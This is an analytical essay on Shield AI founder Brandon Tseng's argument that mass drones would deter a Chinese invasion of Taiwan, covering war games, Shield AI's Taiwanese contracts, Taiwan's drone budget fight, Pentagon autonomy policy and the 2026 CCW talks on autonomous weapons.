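Tseng cites Ukraine as evidence that large numbers of drones deter. If "even hundreds of thousands of drones" had been massed along the border shortly before the invasion, he told the podcast, "I promise you that Putin would not have invaded."

Nobody can guarantee that drones would deter an invasion, because deterrence by denial depends on what the attacker believes. Putin was badly wrong about the forces Ukraine already had. It was public knowledge that Ukraine had an army of nearly 200,000, eight years' experience of fighting in the Donbas and a fresh supply of American and British anti-tank missiles. Yet researchers at RUSI, a London think tank, concluded in 2022 that Moscow had planned to take the country in about ten days and annex it by August. Moscow could have dismissed drones as well, especially since no one had yet seen small drones stop an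 army. In the most recent war in which drones had made a big difference, between Azerbaijan and Armenia in 2020, they had helped the attacker.

Hundreds of thousands of drones would have been hard to miss. Russian generals might have considered how Ukraine would use them, but they might also have proposed jamming the drones or bombing the warehouses before invading. Russia kept attacking through 2025, when Ukraine was building millions of drones and Russian commanders knew what they could do. This is a reason to be less confident that a visible mass of drones is enough to deter an attack, though not a decisive one, because it is harder to make a government give up a war than to keep it from starting one.

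The argument works better for Taiwan now than for Ukraine in 2022. China's officers have watched drones kill Russian soldiers for years, so Taiwan would have less trouble convincing them the threat is real. Taiwan would still have to show that its drones can find ships over open water despite jamming, which is a different problem from hitting trucks in a field.

Some experimental work on drones and deterrence offers Tseng only limited support. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had groups play through a crisis in which an opponent shot down an aircraft. Groups that lost a drone retaliated less than groups that lost a plane with people on board. This makes drones safer to use in a crisis but weaker as a warning. China has to assume that killing the roughly 5,000 Americans on a carrier would bring the United States into the war, but it could shoot down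 5,000 drones without assuming the same.

A 2020 RAND study, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, reached a similar view from a war game involving China, the United States and Japan. The study suggested that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones, and in the game the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. A single game set in an imagined future is suggestive at most. The point about warnings applies mainly to American drones. China doesn't doubt that Taiwan cares about its own survival, so the island's drones need only look able to sink the fleet.

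### War games over the strait

The best-known public war game of an invasion of Taiwan comes from CSIS, a Washington think tank. In *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), its researchers ran the game 24 times, with a Chinese landing in 2026 and different assumptions about who would fight and with what. China failed to conquer Taiwan in most runs. The United States usually lost two carriers, dozens of other ships and hundreds of aircraft. The Belfer Center, summarising such games, says the United States could run out of long-range munitions within the first week.

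Tseng is right that carriers would be in serious danger. But in the CSIS war games, long-range anti-ship missiles fired from bombers, along with submarines, did much of the damage to the Chinese fleet. These weapons are expensive, and the United States has too few of them. Cheap drones could help by making China waste its air-defence missiles, or by finding ships for the better weapons to hit. It's much less clear that drones could sink the ships alone, since a small warhead may disable a big ship's radar but leave it afloat.

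In *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), Stacie Pettyjohn, Hannah Dennis and Molly Campbell of CNAS, another Washington think tank, examined how each side might use drones in a war over Taiwan and compared this with the war in Ukraine. They found that drones would matter, but that Ukraine's methods would not transfer directly because American forces would have to operate over much greater distances. They recommended stockpiling a mix of cheap and more capable drones before a war. They also warned that China could begin with the advantage because of its varied fleet of military drones and its enormous commercial drone industry.

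American commanders seem to want drones mainly to gain time. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads US forces in the Pacific, told The Washington Post that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" that would make Chinese forces miserable for a month while the rest of his forces arrived. That goal is more modest than replacing aircraft carriers, and probably more realistic.

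All of this assumes an invasion, but a blockade is China's most likely strategy, according to the Belfer Center's study of both scenarios. China's coast guard and maritime militia could stop merchant ships without firing a shot, while its navy stood by to deter interference. According to the study, US leaders probably wouldn't use fully autonomous weapons in that situation, because a mistake could start the war they were trying to avoid. They would probably limit such systems to gathering intelligence and perhaps laying advanced mines.

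A blockade would also cut Taiwan's energy supplies, which attack drones can't replace even though they can threaten Chinese warships. In *Lights Out?* (2025), a set of 26 war games on a blockade, CSIS researchers found that energy was Taiwan's weakest point, with natural gas running out in about ten days.

Surveillance drones would be useful in a blockade, and Tseng has been saying that they get too little attention. He told War on the Rocks that the US military probably watches less than 10% of the important terrain in a war zone over a day, and that weapons "only work if you know where to point them". His argument for more surveillance, which is what the V-BAT is for, fits the evidence on Taiwan better than the million-drone army does.

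### Shield AI in Taiwan

Tseng is Taiwanese-American (Liberty Times, *台裔前「海豹」軍官曾國光創Shield AI 盼自主能力轉化戰略嚇阻*, 2026), and his company has spent the past year or so building a business in Taiwan. In September 2025, Shield AI signed an agreement with AIDC, a Taiwanese aircraft manufacturer, to support its products on the island and train people to use them (Shield AI, 2025). It also opened an office in the Taipei 101 skyscraper.

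In February 2026 Shield AI won a contract with NCSIST, the military's main research institute, to put Hivemind into Taiwanese drones. StratNews Global's *Taipei Turns to Shield AI to Strengthen Unmanned Warfare Systems* says the two sides did not disclose the price. In May Shield AI (2026) announced a memorandum of understanding with Thunder Tiger, a Taiwanese maker of drones and uncrewed boats.

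The companies tested the boats on 29 July in Dapeng Bay, on Taiwan's south-west coast, according to Focus Taiwan's *Thunder Tiger, Shield AI demonstrate mission autonomy software* (2026). In *Shield AI and Thunder Tiger demo autonomous USV swarm in Taiwan*, Liao (2026) reports that several boats carried out a coordinated reconnaissance mission without direct human control.

A week later Shield AI (2026) announced that three NCSIST drones had taken off, divided up a search area, avoided a no-fly zone and landed by themselves. NCSIST's engineers had built the AI pilots in under three months with Shield AI's help, and the institute expanded the contract. That is quick work. But the drones stayed in contact with one another during the search, and the announcement mentions no jamming, so the test leaves open whether they could do it in a war. (Who decides to fire if the links do fail is a separate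 question.)

Tseng used the occasion to argue for autonomy: "You can build ten million drones, but you can't train ten million drone pilots." Taken literally, this exaggerates the problem, since one pilot can fly a new attack drone as soon as the last one has hit something. The number of pilots needed depends on how many drones must be in the air at once. His argument is strongest for Taiwan, which has a small army and might have only hours to attack a fleet approaching its beaches, whereas crews in Ukraine can spread their attacks over months.

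The V-BAT sale is smaller and further along. Taiwan's Coast Guard chose the aircraft in July 2026 and will get 12, according to Naval News' *Shield AI Delivers First V-BAT to Taiwan Coast Guard* (2026), which is based on a company press release. The Coast Guard displayed the first arrivals at the Port of Taipei on 7 October. The aircraft will fly patrol and law-enforcement missions from ships, and Tseng said they would help protect the strait from "illegal activity and hostile actors". A larger order may follow. Taiwan Security Monitor cites a report that Taiwan's Navy is designing its next warship with a hangar for the V-BAT or a similar aircraft.

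Tseng told Masters of Scale that about two-thirds of Shield AI's revenue last year came from outside the United States. He therefore stands to gain if governments like Taiwan's believe that they need huge numbers of drones and that the drones need AI pilots. When the interviewer asked whether defence companies benefit from unrest, he said that it didn't bother him and that unrest is "not why they do it". He said that he had seen war himself and wants to deter it.

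There is no reason to doubt that he means it, but he was asked who benefits and answered by talking about motives. Shield AI can want peace and still sell more when Taiwan is frightened. The better defence is that some of the fear is justified and Taiwan would need drones even if Shield AI didn't exist.

### Taiwan's drone budget

Taiwan's politicians mostly agree that the island needs drones, but they spent much of 2026 fighting over how to pay for them. The opposition parties, the Kuomintang and the smaller Taiwan People's Party, control the legislature. In May they cut NT$470 billion from the Cabinet's NT$1.25 trillion special defence budget, including the money for Taiwanese-made drones. The Cabinet's June request for 208,200 attack drones was an attempt to restore that funding.

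On 27 August the opposition rejected that as well and passed its own act by 60 votes to 50, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap* (2026). The act provides NT$40 billion a year for six years, or NT$240 billion in total, which is more than the Cabinet had asked for. Unlike the Cabinet's plan, it requires the legislature to approve the money every year. The Kuomintang argued that drones change so fast that a long-term purchase would deliver outdated ones. The act also tells the economy ministry to define "trustworthy supply chains", which matters because China makes so many of the world's drone parts.

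The Kuomintang's concern about outdated drones is reasonable, but yearly funding works only if the budget passes on time. The legislature had approved the 2026 budget just two weeks earlier, after a record delay of 266 days, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes 2026 budget after record delay, drone budget intact* (2026). That budget did include NT$63.4 billion for drones. Analysts quoted in Focus Taiwan's *New drone act could slow Taiwan military procurement* (2026) feared that annual negotiations would slow procurement. Manufacturers deciding whether to build production lines would also want to know whether there will be orders in the third year. ChinaTalk's *Can Taiwan Build Drones* calls the political basis for large purchases "wobbly" and says this has left investors in doubt.

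A week after the vote, the Cabinet tried again, requesting NT$55.9 billion to buy more than 40,000 attack drones, 600 reconnaissance drones and 100 boats in 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes US$19.12 billion supplementary budget* (2026). The premier had not yet decided whether to countersign the opposition's act, which cannot take effect without his signature. If the legislature approves the Cabinet's request, Taiwan will get about 4% of a million-drone army in 2027. US officials often say China wants to be able to invade by that year.

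## Human control and the treaty talks on autonomous weapons (2013–2026)

The Taiwanese drones that divided up a search area in August were used only for searching. An armed drone with similar software could find and attack a ship without human approval, and Tseng has addressed that possibility at least three times since 2023.

### Tseng on lethal decisions

In his 2023 Senate statement, Tseng called the weaponisation of autonomous systems "inevitable". He cited as a precedent a Tomahawk anti-ship missile that the US Navy fielded in the 1980s. A crew would fire it towards an area where they expected Soviet ships, and the missile would search with its own sensors and attack what it found. Tseng described it as "arguably the first operational fully autonomous weapon" and wrote that people had doubted it at first but now generally trusted it.

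The Navy withdrew the anti-ship Tomahawk in the 1990s without ever firing it in combat. The missile could take half an hour to reach a distant Soviet ship, and by then that ship might have left and a neutral one arrived. The military came to trust mostly the Tomahawks that hit fixed targets on land, which planners had chosen in advance.

Ten months later, in *Shield AI's Founder on Death, Drones in Ukraine, and the AI Weapon*, MacColl (2024) described Tseng as "firmly opposed" to fully autonomous weapons, meaning ones in which the AI itself decides when to kill. He told her that using lethal force "will always be a human decision", and that a change in the US position was "a crazy hypothetical", because "no one wants that". In the same interview he said that one person could command a million drones. At one approval per second, that person would need more than eleven days to approve a single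 strike by each drone.

In 2026 Tseng told Masters of Scale that the decision to use lethal force is "100% a human decision". He said this was the policy of Shield AI, the Pentagon and NATO, and that even America's adversaries claimed to want the same. In 2023 he had written that those adversaries had no qualms about leaving the guardrails off their AI. The two remarks can both be true if the adversaries are lying, which the word "claimed" hints at, though he didn't say so directly.

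The three positions are consistent only if the human decision is to send out a weapon with certain orders. Tseng seems to mean something like this, because he told the podcast that the system then helps carry out "the commander's intent". The 1980s missile meets this condition because an officer decided to launch it. But Tseng also describes that missile as fully autonomous, which means that forty years ago the Navy already had the kind of weapon he says no one wants. If he instead means that a human must approve each target, an AI pilot can't attack when jamming cuts its link, and he says that jamming affects "every single mission in Ukraine".

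He also compared his systems to his Tesla, which will never start flying on its own because nobody built it to fly. The comparison addresses the science-fiction fear that machines will do things they weren't built to do, but not the more realistic worry that a drone built to sink ships will sink the wrong one.

### What the Pentagon's policy requires

Tseng quoted the policy correctly in 2023. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human to approve each strike. In a 2018 paper for the international talks in Geneva, US officials wrote that human judgment meant people being involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and that manual control wasn't necessary.

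The 2023 text permits autonomous weapons, with conditions. Senior officials must review most of them before development starts and again before troops get them, although the deputy defence secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more instructions. MacColl wrote in 2024 that the US military wasn't buying fully autonomous weapons but didn't ban companies from developing them.

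So the official policy is looser than Tseng's summary of it, unless by "decision" he means only the decision to launch.

### A jammed drone

Suppose a soldier on Taiwan's west coast launches an attack drone at an invasion fleet 40 kilometres out, and Chinese jamming cuts the link after five minutes. What the drone does next depends on its software and the instructions the soldier gave it before launch.

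The jammed drone could turn back. Humans would then have made every lethal decision, but jamming would have stopped the attack, and Tseng has argued since 2021 against relying on drones that jamming can defeat. The drone could also continue to a ship that the soldier had chosen, or fly to a patch of sea that the soldier had marked and attack the first landing ship it recognised.

If the drone selects which landing ship to attack, the soldier has decided that landing ships in that area, at that hour, may be sunk. The software identifies a grey shape as a landing ship and selects it over the next one, and nobody can correct it. China has rehearsed carrying army vehicles on civilian ferries, so even a human looking at the picture might be unsure what to do.

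Whether this drone counts as an autonomous weapon depends on the definition:

| Definition | Soldier picks the ship | Soldier picks an area and a type of ship |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | No, semi-autonomous | Yes |
| Draft from the Geneva talks (March 2026) | No | Yes |
| China's paper for the Geneva talks (2018) | No | Almost certainly not |

The Geneva draft, which ThePrint quoted in March 2026, covered systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention. The directive defines autonomous weapons in much the same way, but it also lets an operator select a specific group of targets. A soldier who designates a particular flotilla might therefore be using a semi-autonomous weapon, even though the drone chooses which ship to attack.

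China's 2018 definition is far narrower. It lists five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it starts, that it kills regardless of circumstances or target, and that it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone that looks for landing ships and ditches in the sea when its battery runs low falls well outside this definition. A country could therefore support a ban on the weapons China described and still build drones of this kind.

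### The talks from 2013 to September 2026

In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons. That November the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss them. The CCW restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. It now has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

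Discussions began in 2014 and moved slowly. Members affirmed eleven guiding principles in 2019, which the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* describes as a starting point for the later talks. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject the same year. The United States voted for it, Russia voted against it, and China abstained.

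The experts finished in early September 2026. Their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, set out what they had agreed after 30 days of formal sessions over three years, according to a transcript of a meeting the following week, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text describes what a lethal autonomous weapons system is, affirms that the laws of war apply to it, requires human judgment and control, and covers reducing risks and holding people responsible. Italy's delegate said that humans could exercise this control "directly or indirectly". Orders given before launch might count as indirect control, so the text doesn't clearly rule out the jammed drone.

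The draft U.N. agreement could have been stronger. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions, and that Washington had formally approached at least six governments for support. The Washington Post later found that the two countries had removed several safeguards, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). Austria's delegate complained of "important paragraphs deleted" at the last minute. France listed some of the missing provisions, including limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters.

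The American delegate praised the definition and the paragraphs on human judgment, and proposed that countries voluntarily compare how they apply the law. Russia saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how its forces keep control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful to civilians. That is possible if the weapons aim better than frightened soldiers do, but it is also a reason for rules that separate accurate weapons from inaccurate ones.

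### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a General Assembly committee for the CCW to start negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons, up from the 156 that Stop Killer Robots (2025) counted for a milder resolution the year before. Five voted against and nine abstained. The five were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. (Magnus Løvold's newsletter comes from Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.)

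That list makes it hard to believe Palmer Luckey's 2024 claim that "many of our adversaries" were running "a shadow campaign" at the UN to trick Western countries into holding back on AI, because Russia and North Korea would have been working against that campaign. Luckey co-founded Anduril, another American maker of military drones. Tseng's remarks to MacColl were much milder. He does not mention a treaty in that interview, in the Senate statement or on Masters of Scale, so none of them shows whether he would support one.

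The decision fell to the CCW's review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Its committee chair, Elmer Schialer of Peru, had proposed 30 days of negotiations over two years, ending with a draft protocol in 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish in one year. The United States proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). Britain, France and Germany proposed negotiating first and settling the legal status later.

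Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how Schialer's plan was weakened during the week. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody could fully explain, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the text still included "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 they had been removed. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with a target of 2028.

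The change of verb may matter less than it seemed to at the time. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, created a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty. The noun "instrument" is the bigger loss, because it could mean a protocol or a set of guidelines, and Russia or the United States can veto either. Løvold's conclusion that both countries got what they wanted is nearly right, but Washington had asked for five years and an explicitly non-binding text, and it got neither.

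Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate outside the CCW. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, after the CCW had failed to ban them. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties. Campaigners count 130 countries that favour a binding treaty on autonomous weapons (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Even if all 130 joined one, it might not legally bind either of the large forces facing each other across the Taiwan Strait.

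### What China has said

China's position is between those of the two camps. It told the General Assembly in October 2025 that it "supports the negotiation of an international legally binding instrument when the conditions are mature" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*, 2025). It wanted agreement on what these weapons are and what the rules would cover before negotiations began. In a working paper the next month, China (2025) called for consensus and for balancing humanitarian concerns against "legitimate military security needs".

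The September text largely met the first condition, because every CCW member accepted its description of the weapons. China welcomed the text, but at the preparatory meeting it asked only for a "mutually acceptable mandate", while Austria and South Africa asked for treaty negotiations. China can also declare the "mature" condition unmet for as long as it likes. But China wasn't among the five countries that voted no in October, so it has avoided the open refusal that Washington and Moscow chose.

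China's record elsewhere is mixed. At the CCW's previous review conference, in 2021, its ambassador urged great powers to show restraint in developing AI weapons and opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority", according to the South China Morning Post. China later declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI in Seoul (Fortune, 2024), but two months after that Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China has also kept building the drones described earlier. This doesn't prove bad faith, since the United States is building them too, but a government that wanted to look reasonable while keeping its options open would act in much the same way.

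### Would limits survive a race?

Tseng's race argument can support the American refusal, whether or not he would use it that way. If the United States and China both promised to keep a human in charge of every strike and China cheated, jamming would stop American drones and leave Chinese ones flying. Taiwan could lose the island if it kept the promise too.

Cheating on a treaty would be easy because autonomy is mostly software. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they can't tell by looking whether a drone needs permission to attack, and an engineer could change that with an update after they leave. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that each weapon's operators keep a tamper-proof record of who authorised each attack, for investigators to check later. This might work after a suspicious incident in peacetime, but a government willing to break the treaty would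 be unlikely to hand over honest records during an invasion.

In 1995, CCW members banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. The ban has largely held without any inspections. It is the CCW's best precedent for banning autonomous weapons, but it is inconclusive because many generals think they need autonomous drones, while few thought they needed blinding lasers to win.

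Treaty supporters see the arms race as a reason to hurry. South Africa told the September meeting that rising military spending and tension were reasons to negotiate rather than retreat, and Austria said the speed of the technology left "no more time to dwell". They have a point, because a weapon becomes harder to ban once armies have trained with it and companies depend on selling it. In a Reuters story, Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants binding rules, pointed to media reports that fully autonomous systems were already in early use in Ukraine.

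Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* also gives a less flattering explanation for the American position. It argues that Washington fears losing its lead in military AI under international rules. Better inspections wouldn't remove that fear, because the United States would be giving something up even if everyone complied. A limit on autonomy would also shift the competition to factories and trained pilots, and China has more of both to draw on. That weakens the case for freezing the competition now, which Tseng's view that America leads in software while China is improving faster might otherwise support.

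How much a treaty would limit Taiwan's defense depends on what it banned. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and ones whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control. Taiwan could accept much of that and keep its drones for sinking ships, though it might also want drones to attack troops on the beaches. The Red Cross recommended in 2021 that humans should also be able to supervise the remaining weapons and switch them off in time. Taiwan could not easily accept that requirement, because a drone would have to abandon its attack whenever jamming cut the link to its operator.

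Negotiating would not have committed Washington to any of these. Under the consensus rule it could have rejected the final text, and meanwhile it would have learned whether China meant what it said. The objection is that even failed negotiations stigmatize a weapon. India, which wants to avoid "stigmatization" of new technologies, made a version of this argument in September. Allies might also refuse to use weapons that most of the world had spent two years trying to ban.

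### Accidents at machine speed

Besides cheating, the talks have to deal with the danger that autonomous weapons will start a battle by mistake. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer imagined two swarms monitoring each other at close range during a crisis, when each has to react within seconds or risk destruction. One swarm mistakes a glint of sunlight for a missile launch and fires, the other fires back, and a battle begins before either government has time to intervene.

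Something similar has happened in the stock market. In May 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped push the Dow Jones index down by about 9% within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall. No exchange could impose a pause on two hostile navies, and if they were jamming each other's communications, they might not be able to call off their own drones.

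The evidence that autonomous weapons could start a war by mistake is thin. Altmann and Sauer describe a mechanism but don't measure how often it would occur, and the RAND war game offers only one example. The thousands of drone attacks in Ukraine add little evidence because the two sides are already at war. The risk matters most in a blockade in which neither side has yet fired, the situation the Belfer Center thinks is most likely. A drone that only watches can't start a war by misreading a glint, which is one more reason to begin with the surveillance that Tseng recommends.

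Governments can reduce this risk without knowing what is in each other's software. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for encounters between their warships, including a ban on simulated attacks. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous craft. It could require armed drones to keep a certain distance from the other side's ships, and each navy could check compliance on its own radar. The United States and China reached an understanding about encounters between their ships and aircraft in 2014, and they could extend it to drones without Russia's consent.
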